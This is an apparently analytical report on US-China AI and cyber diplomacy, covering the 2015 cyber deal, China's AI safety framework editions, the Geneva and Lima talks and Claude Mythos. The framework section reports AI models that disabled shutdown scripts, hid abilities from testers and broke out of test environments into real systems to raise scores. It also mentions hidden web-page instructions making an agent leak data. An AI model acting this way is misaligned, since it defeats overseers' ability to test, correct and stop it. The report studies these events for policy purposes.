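In March 2018 a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) stated that China conducted and supported theft from the computer networks of American companies. The investigation behind it described a practice "spanning more than a decade", which implies that the theft had never stopped. The State Department was more cautious and said in July only that it was monitoring China's adherence to the agreement (Mitchell, 2018). USTR's November update then reported that the thefts were becoming more frequent and more sophisticated. USTR had a stake in the findings, because they were the legal basis for the tariffs.

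More specific evidence came in December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, as members of a group called APT10. Prosecutors alleged, but had not proven in court, that the group broke into companies that store and manage data for other businesses, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. According to the Department of Justice, the campaign ran from about 2006 to 2018, so it continued after the agreement. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain, which had obtained a similar promise in 2015, made the same complaint, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

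The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, but prosecutors tied the APT10 defendants to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Some of the hacking may have moved from the army to the ministry. That would fit both the fall in detected break-ins and the later charges, although APT10 was allegedly active the whole time. A FireEye analyst told Axios (*DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations*, 2018) that the new indictment might pause operations but probably wouldn't stop them. Hacking arguably followed the same pattern after 2014.

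### Why intent is hard to prove

An accuser has to show that someone in China broke into a network, that the government ordered or knowingly supported the break-in, and that the purpose was to help companies. Security firms can often establish the first point, though rarely with certainty.

FireEye believed that Chinese hacking involved military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying degrees of state support. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that China not sponsor cyber theft and that it act against any it learned about.

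Purpose is the hardest to prove, because the same stolen file can serve several purposes. Navigation software, for example, could help guide a missile or improve a commercial product. FireEye wrote that it often could not classify such thefts without seeing how the data was used. That use happens inside Chinese ministries and companies. Experts on the agreement considered the hacking of private defence contractors a "gray area" for the same reason, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. Even the 2018 presidential memorandum listed both military modernisation and economic development among the goals that the thefts served.

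Rosenstein inferred the purpose from the victims, many of whom worked in industries that China had singled out in its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. The overlap is suggestive, but the plan covers ten advanced manufacturing industries, and some of them, such as aerospace, also interest a military intelligence service. Kimmel thinks the agreement was unenforceable because neither government trusts the other to judge intent, and he expects the same difficulty with promises about frontier AI. The nuclear test ban avoids this problem by prohibiting every nuclear explosion, so a monitoring station only has to detect an explosion.

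The wording was still somewhat useful to Washington. Before 2015, China had not accepted that commercial theft was different from other spying. After the agreement, American and British officials could accuse China of breaking its own promise.

### Lines that went unanswered

The 2015 summit also produced two arrangements for urgent communication. The cyber agreement included a hotline for disputes over requests for help, and the two militaries completed a new annex on crisis communications. A post on the legal website Lawfare, quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), gave reasons for scepticism about the cyber hotline. The Chinese military had several times failed to respond to tests of the existing military hotline, and had not responded in 2001 after a US EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese jet near Hainan. The new hotline also seemed to cover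 only cybercrime, not cyber problems that affect national security.

China pulled back from dialogue after the 2001 collision, as it had after the Belgrade bombing. Kimmel writes that China suspended law enforcement dialogues, among other talks, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, although the officials who ran those dialogues had nothing to do with her trip.

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel does not give China's reasons. The officers on duty may have lacked permission to talk, or the leadership may have refused contact as a protest. Clearer procedures could solve only the first problem. A protest is plausible because Beijing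 had already suspended contacts in 2022 to express displeasure. China has been least willing to use a crisis line when relations are at their worst, which is when American officials most want one.

A signed agreement to keep a line open therefore does not ensure that anyone will answer it. Kimmel warns that China might also leave a hotline unused in a politically sensitive AI incident. That is a risk for the channel the two presidents agreed to create in September 2026.

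Regular use might make a hotline more dependable. At their first cyber dialogue, in December 2015, the two governments agreed on procedures for their hotline and planned a joint exercise for the following spring. Officials who deal with each other regularly at least know whom to call. But the military hotline also had routine tests, and the Chinese side did not always answer.

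## How Beijing's official view of AI risk changed, 2024 to 2026

Chinese officials will take an American warning about an AI system more seriously if their own government already regards the danger as real. The best record of the government's view is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and remedies. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new edition every September since 2024. In the 2024 edition, the committee wrote that it could not rule out AI competing with humans for control. In the 2026 edition, it described models that had refused to shut down and broken into real computer systems.

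### Legal force

TC260 writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and AI regulator. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). For version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 drew on research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies close to the CAC, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

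Companies do not have to follow the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

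The framework can also lead to binding rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the method into a formal standard.

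China is closest to binding rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

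### What changed between the editions

TC260's treatment of loss of control moved from speculation to reported events. Version 1.0 of its framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

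A text box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to raise their scores. The framework lists such behaviour alongside hallucination as an inherent defect of models. The preface adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether this will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

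The section on cyberattacks in version 3.0 covers both misuse and loss of control. TC260 writes that an attacker can now launch a complex operation by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail structurally. The section also describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, forms an intention to attack and carries the attack out without a human attacker directing it.

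Version 1.0 already mentioned the risk that AI could help people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 2.0 was more specific, warning that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through models that retrieve information. It also told developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. Other official documents have been less consistent about biology. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 mentioned the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals, but its biological, nuclear and cyber sections mentioned no AI risk. The newsletter AI Safety in China suggested that this difference might only reflect a wish to advertise a workshop that China had hosted with the chemical weapons inspectorate. In September 2026, shortly before version 3.0 appeared, the same newsletter reported that the CAC had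 flagged biological risks from AI.

Open-weight models are the most awkward subject for TC260 because Chinese companies publish so many of them. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It warned that defects in a published model spread to everything built on it, and that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how defects spread.

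In Version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model and that no update will reach every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders have little chance to audit them. Most leading American models are closed. The comparison is fair, if limited, but it also lets Beijing acknowledge the danger of open models without discouraging a strategy that Xi supports. In July 2026 he "doubled down" on open-source AI, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

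### How a view reaches the leadership

Experts exert influence most regularly through the standards system. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list state technical institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group and chose Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, to chair it. Its vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and other state bodies, according to AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that by May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards with representatives of more than 200 organisations.

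Laboratories and think tanks supply this system with evidence. Zhou's laboratory helped build PACEbench, a test of whether models can break into realistic computer networks. In 2025, none of the seven models tested got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the threat was not yet significant. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests Chinese models and helps write standards.

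Other think tanks bring in foreign arguments. In February 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, partly about non-state actors. A month later the Tsinghua centre published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays on how such groups might misuse AI. One essay is about whether China and the United States can contain the risk.

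Foreign specialists also visited China shortly before the May 2026 summit to discuss loss of control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. In July the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined Zhou and the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan at a safety forum in Shanghai. AI Safety in China listed self-improving AI among the forum's topics. Such visits give Chinese scientists arguments to pass on, but nobody has shown that a particular visit changed an official text.

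It is hard to tell what the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, adds to these channels, because its member institutions already advise the government independently. The association may also be losing importance. In 2025, Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing has promoted, to replace it as China's main body for AI safety. Version 3.0 names that organisation as a platform for cooperation.

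Experts occasionally speak to the leaders directly. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured to the Politburo at one of its regular study sessions. The official account reported what Xi said afterwards but not what Zheng had said. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

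The bureaucracy then took up Xi's language. Five months later, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI security incidents, which AI Safety in China described as a framework for classifying and grading them. Version 3.0 repeats Xi's list of monitoring, warning and response almost word for word. Some of its language therefore reflects what Xi had already said, and is poor evidence that experts persuaded him.

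### Signals from the top

In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver needs dependable brakes to accelerate with confidence. He was presenting safety as a means of developing AI faster. The Chinese ambassador in Washington made a similar comparison before the May 2026 summit.

Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. He said the authorities should pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260, the standards committee, had used "inherent" as a category of risk in its 2024 framework and added "derivative" in 2025, so Xi's speechwriters seem to have adopted its categories. The speech is better evidence of where the wording came from than of how worried Xi is.

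Two months later, senior officials emphasised different dangers. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. State Security Minister Chen Yixin then published a list of six risks that did not include loss of control. The first was hostile forces using AI-made rumours and fake videos to threaten China's political system. The second was cyberattacks, with two American models as examples. The other four were leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

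A security minister can be expected to worry about enemies first, but his worries matter here because his ministry would have a say in any agreement that gave Americans information about Chinese models. He would trust Washington to help with little on his list.

### How much priority loss of control gets

In November 2025, two months after version 2.0 of the framework, CAICT published a ranking of AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave loss of control over human-level AI medium-to-low priority because it would be very harmful but was unlikely to happen soon. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring. The ranking is the clearest evidence that a prominent warning in an official framework does not necessarily lead to urgent action.

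It is also nearly a year older than version 3.0. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, before it had published results on most of these risks. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and the first results were about agents that run on users' own devices.

The regulator's binding rules have mainly controlled political content. Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. CAICT found that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests look more at whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values. A model can do very well on a compliance test and still help someone write malware.

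Companies have reason to approach safety in the same way. When state television asked Wen how a voluntary framework could change companies' behaviour, he said regulators might measure them against it and customers would trust them more. Neither motive requires a company to worry about losing control of its models. CAICT made a similar commercial case in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), calling safety a "core" that must sit inside the "flywheel" of development for the industry to grow well.

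Chinese companies have taken some safety measures that no law required. In February 2026, 13 of them signed commitments on agent safety, and in September *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the companies' willingness to slow releases and Beijing's tighter rules as part of a ten-year contest over whose AI developing countries will use. On that view, caution helps Chinese companies sell their models.

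Legislation has moved slowly too. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in late 2025 mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or release of an extremely dangerous model. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on such a law.

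### What moved the texts

The spread of agents is the best-documented cause. TC260 writes in version 3.0 that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and Wen gave the same reason for the document's new section on agents. Chinese agencies had already dealt with security problems in OpenClaw, an agent program that spread rapidly in China early in 2026. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database about security flaws in some versions. In mid-March, the national cyber emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the program's Chinese nickname, and the phrase drew more than a million views on one social network.

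TC260 then drafted a guide to deploying OpenClaw safely and, on 4 April, listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. Work on agent standards had begun before OpenClaw became popular, so OpenClaw probably sped up the change rather than starting it.

The documented cause of the changes in version 2.0 is technical progress in general. The CAC said the new edition incorporated the past year's developments, and Sheehan and Singer single out reasoning models and the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

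Foreign evidence clearly affected version 3.0. Its text box names no company, but the description of models breaking into outside systems to get a better test score closely matches the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the American platform Hugging Face. The warning about self-improvement is harder to trace, because the subject came up at the Shanghai forum two months earlier but was also widely discussed elsewhere.

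Tests of Chinese models may have influenced Beijing's view of AI risk, but the evidence is circumstantial. In 2025 CAICT examined 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of more sophisticated malicious prompts.

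These results fit the stronger language on cyberattacks in version 3.0, and CAICT has a vice-chair in TC260's working group. Concordia AI, the research group that publishes AI Safety in China, reported in May 2026 that Chinese and foreign models were becoming better protected against misuse but were not becoming safer against loss of control. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed its test environment. This finding may have come too late for TC260's drafters to use, or they may have preferred foreign examples to Chinese ones.

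### Why concern does not lead straight to a bargain

Chinese leaders understood the danger of nuclear weapons for decades before they accepted a test ban. Concern about AI could likewise lead them to regulate at home, build better defences or try to catch up, none of which requires an agreement with Washington. Most of the measures officials have described in version 3.0 are of this kind. One of the experts involved spoke of companies assessing themselves, outside bodies checking the results and regulators carrying out spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese ministries and developers and did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

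TC260 also counts American policy among the dangers. Version 3.0 lists export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, an appendix makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI. If the United States offered to cooperate on safety but kept its chip controls, it would still be maintaining something the framework counts as an AI risk, even while helping to reduce another.

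Beijing prefers a wider forum than the bilateral talks. The day after version 3.0 of the framework appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it while arguing that the United Nations should play a leading role, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported. The framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority", which is hard to reconcile with a binding limit on frontier models.

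The danger described in TC260's text box gives China its best reason to talk to the United States. If an agent escapes from an American laboratory and attacks computers in China, no Chinese standard will have governed its training or testing. Beijing would want to know quickly what the agent was and how to stop it, and only the Americans could tell it. This is a good argument for an incident channel, but a much weaker one for limiting China's own models, unless China could obtain similar limits on American models in return.

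## The Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge of 2024

Before Beijing published the first edition of its safety framework, the Biden administration asked China to discuss the dangers of AI, but Beijing was not interested at first. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls a "cold shoulder" from Beijing. Chinese officials felt that competition over AI was intensifying and were unhappy about American export controls.

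Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed the subject with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, and eventually the two presidents did too. Gewirtz gives two reasons for Beijing's change of mind. Chinese officials saw that other countries expected the two strongest powers to show leadership on AI, and they decided they had little to lose by talking. He leaves open whether the Americans persuaded them or they gave in to repeated requests. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested similar motives to the South China Morning Post (2024). He thought China hoped to gain insight and influence from such talks and to look like a responsible power. Neither explanation depends on Beijing fearing a particular AI system.

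McGuire writes that the Chinese government has long sought an AI dialogue as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. That may be true of later years, but it does not fit Gewirtz's account of the first approach.

Unofficial talks had started much earlier. In Brookings' *From Geneva, AI security and US-China dialogue*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, so these talks began around 2019. They may have familiarized Beijing with the subject, though Gewirtz does not mention them.

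### What the presidents authorised at Woodside

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety, while Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced them without mentioning risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable", with the form and substance still unclear. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* noted that the Chinese government listed AI first among the areas of cooperation, while the White House listed it third.

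The presidents had therefore authorised a meeting without agreeing on its purpose. Chinese officials could follow Xi's instructions by discussing United Nations rules or chips, while American officials could follow Biden's by discussing loss of control.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and Wang seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. Sullivan told the newspaper that both men were convinced "at a conceptual level" that the technology required some cooperation, but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Sullivan has an interest in showing that his diplomacy achieved something, which makes his admission about urgency more credible.

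### Two delegations in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

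McGuire writes that the United States sent leading technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gives a similar account, and concludes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides had expected different conversations.

The official lists of participants are less one-sided. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator, the CAC, among the participants. Asia Society noted that no technical agencies took part on the American side. Neither government named its junior delegates, so it is unclear how many of them could have discussed a model test in detail. But China chose a regional diplomat to lead its delegation, while the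 United States chose two officials who worked on technology.

The Americans outlined the areas where they thought the two countries shared the greatest risk, according to McGuire. Singer says they wanted a detailed discussion of the most extreme dangers. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's summary mentions military uses.

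The Chinese foreign ministry described a broader exchange. According to its summary, translated by Geopolitechs, both sides explained their views on AI's risks and their measures to govern it, and China argued that the United Nations should play the leading role in global rules. The ministry mentioned China's "stern stance" on American restrictions only after these points. Chinese state media praised the delegation's conduct, and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited observers who credited China with a responsible attitude.

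Both sides confirm that China raised export controls, but they differ over how much of the meeting this took up. China's foreign ministry had reason to put the discussion of risks first, and Americans who arrived with high hopes had reason to remember the complaints. Chinese officials would also have considered chips part of the subject, since the controls restrict China's AI development and the American department that runs them was represented at the meeting. The White House had its own grievance, and told the Chinese delegation that it was concerned about misuse of AI "including by the PRC".

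### Why the Chinese side seemed unmoved

Former American officials disagree about what the Chinese response meant. Sullivan thinks it was largely sincere. In his view, China was less focused than American companies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Its officials therefore saw loss of control as abstract and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through their economy. He also says they naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on a capability.

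Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not fallen behind by choice. His evidence is mostly from 2026, two years after the talks, when leading Chinese laboratories were complaining about their shortage of computing power. It is better evidence of what engineers thought then than of what the officials in Geneva thought. McGuire goes further and treats the complaints about chips as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to catch up with the United States in AI.

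The safety framework of September 2024 provides a little evidence here. It already mentioned loss of control, and the CAC, which guided its drafting, had sent officials to Geneva, so at least some Chinese officials knew the argument and treated the danger as remote. This fits Sullivan's account well but does not refute McGuire's, because officials who thought the danger was remote would lose little by using the meeting to complain about chips.

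Analysts disagree about why China appears less worried than the United States about terrorists misusing AI, a risk that might otherwise have been easier common ground. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to ChinaTalk, in what he called a "half-baked take", that China worries less about attacks by foreign non-state actors and mainly fears the United States itself. Gewirtz described the Communist Party under Xi as preoccupied with worst cases. He thought it was relatively calm about AI and biological or chemical weapons because of its assumptions about what AI adds to existing means, and that those assumptions might be changing. The disagreement matters to negotiators because better evidence about what a model can do could change those assumptions, but would do less to persuade a government that did not feel threatened by terrorists in the first place.

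### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, after Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ..." and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

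The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) included the nuclear sentence in almost the same words but left out the one on military AI. A few hours later, the ministry released a spokesperson's fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included the military AI sentence and another on the need to deal with AI's risks. The initial omission is therefore poor evidence that China had objected.

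Officials have said little publicly about how they negotiated the pledge. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter remarked that the two sides had obviously settled it in advance. Sullivan did not dispute this, and said only that they had not reached the agreement at Woodside but had now. A reporter also said that China had recently refused to sign a declaration from Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches. Asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for its decision-making.

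The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although both governments presented it as an agreement about AI. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack, analyse intelligence, choose targets or recommend a response without breaking it. A president with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still be making the decision. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a much broader promise than either readout contains.

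The pledge also has no provision for verification. Neither government promised to show the other its procedures, accept inspectors or report changes. Verification would be difficult anyway, because the evidence would be in software and orders that both militaries closely guard.

### Why China accepted this and little else

The pledge required China to give up very little. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of either country handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, so as far as he knew neither side was abandoning a plan to do so. China's other commitments in Lima, on AI risks in general and on caution in military AI, required just as little. McGuire thinks China would refuse limits on what its laboratories develop. The difference between what China accepted and what it avoids is therefore how much it would have to give up. This does not explain the timing, since China would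 have given up equally little by making the same pledge at Woodside a year earlier.

The pledge's equal terms probably helped secure China's agreement. In Lima, Xi told Biden that neither country should deal with the other from a "position of strength" or hold back the other's development to stay ahead. The pledge puts the same duty on both and leaves their warheads, chips and models as they were. A common limit on the computing power used to train a model would also treat both equally in its terms, but China might well refuse it if it preserved the American lead. The dispute over warhead numbers also showed that equal terms are not enough for China when their effects are unequal.

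The pledge also fitted China's nuclear doctrine. A country that promises no first use has less need to fire within minutes if enough of its force can survive an attack. Chinese leaders could therefore keep the launch decision for themselves without much military loss. This is an inference, because neither Chinese account of the Lima meeting gives doctrine as a reason. China also had the same doctrine when it refused the Seoul declaration.

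China's concern for its international standing explains the timing better. Its nuclear build-up was attracting criticism. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited an estimate that China's stockpile had grown from 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 by January 2024, and called the pace a concern. A pledge about human control let China appear responsible without discussing the size of its arsenal. In Lima, Sullivan likewise distinguished arms control, which concerns the number and location of a country's weapons, from reducing the risk of mistakes. At the meeting, Xi spoke of the responsibilities of major countries, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson used the meeting to signal that China was ready to work with the incoming American government.

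A bilateral statement also placed Xi beside the American president, whereas in Seoul China would have been one signatory among many. That may be why Beijing accepted in Lima something close to what it had just refused in Seoul, although the Seoul text may have contained other terms it disliked. The gain in standing gave China a reason to make a promise in November 2024, and nobody in Beijing had much reason to object because the promise required China to give up little.

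### Precedent or exception

In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover called the pledge a big victory for Biden. Sullivan was more modest, telling reporters in Lima that the two countries had to start with basic principles and build from there. He saw a long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. In 2026, he called the pledge a "breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could do something about AI.

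McGuire considers the pledge sensible but thinks it is probably "a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which Washington and Beijing would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He also thinks the pledge offers no template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI.

Sullivan is right that China will endorse a principle on AI, but McGuire is also right that this one required no sacrifice. In November 2026, Bessent announced a similar understanding on major military operations. This is some evidence that the nuclear pledge is not the only agreement of its kind, but the new understanding, as described, would not require either military to give up AI. Further negotiations were needed to test Sullivan's larger hope that principles lead to limits.

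### Why no second round followed

The two governments held no further official round in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and the end of Biden's presidency. Sullivan, Remler and McGuire give no single reason for this. The Geneva meeting had produced no agreement to carry out, and neither government's summary set a date for another meeting. The two sides still disagreed about whether chips belonged on the agenda. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" exchange, in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. The election then left Biden's officials little time.

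RSIS warned after Geneva that AI talks could not be fully separated from the general state of relations. That July, China suspended arms control consultations because of weapons sales to Taiwan, which shows how a dispute over another issue can halt talks. However, none of the three former officials blames that dispute for the lapse in AI talks.

After the Lima meeting, Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks. Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance from Trump's team that it would carry the agreement forward. During the handover he urged the team to take up the dialogue, but found it not particularly interested and much less inclined to regulate AI. Gewirtz recalls that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. By then Washington did not want the talks, so they could not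 have gone ahead even if Beijing had been more willing.

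## Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit of May 2026

The US government was not interested in AI talks until the spring of 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. On 24 April, a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. In mid-May, the two presidents agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. The timing makes Mythos a strong candidate for what prompted the agreement, but it may have changed the views of only one of the two governments.

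### What Mythos could do

The best public measurements come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

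AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to a summary by the security blog AppSec Adventures (2026). No model had completed the attack before. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

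The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* pointed out that the simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring. The result therefore shows that Mythos could sometimes take over a poorly protected company's network, but not that it could take over a large bank's. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

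In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos. Because a second company had matched that result within about a month, governments could no longer treat the problem as one company's unusual product.

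Anthropic launched Mythos alongside Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Anthropic limited access to its own researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security specialists. Software makers had not yet fixed most of the flaws Mythos had found, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Companies with access could look for flaws in their own systems before similar models spread. An unsourced commentary on longform.social (2026) claims that unnamed Chinese organisations asked for access and Anthropic refused.

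### Alarm in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the leaders of America's top banks to discuss the banks' vulnerabilities and came away "spooked", the Los Angeles Times reported. He then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. He publicly warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale, according to Singer. Technology companies objected to reviews, and the White House assured them that any review would be voluntary.

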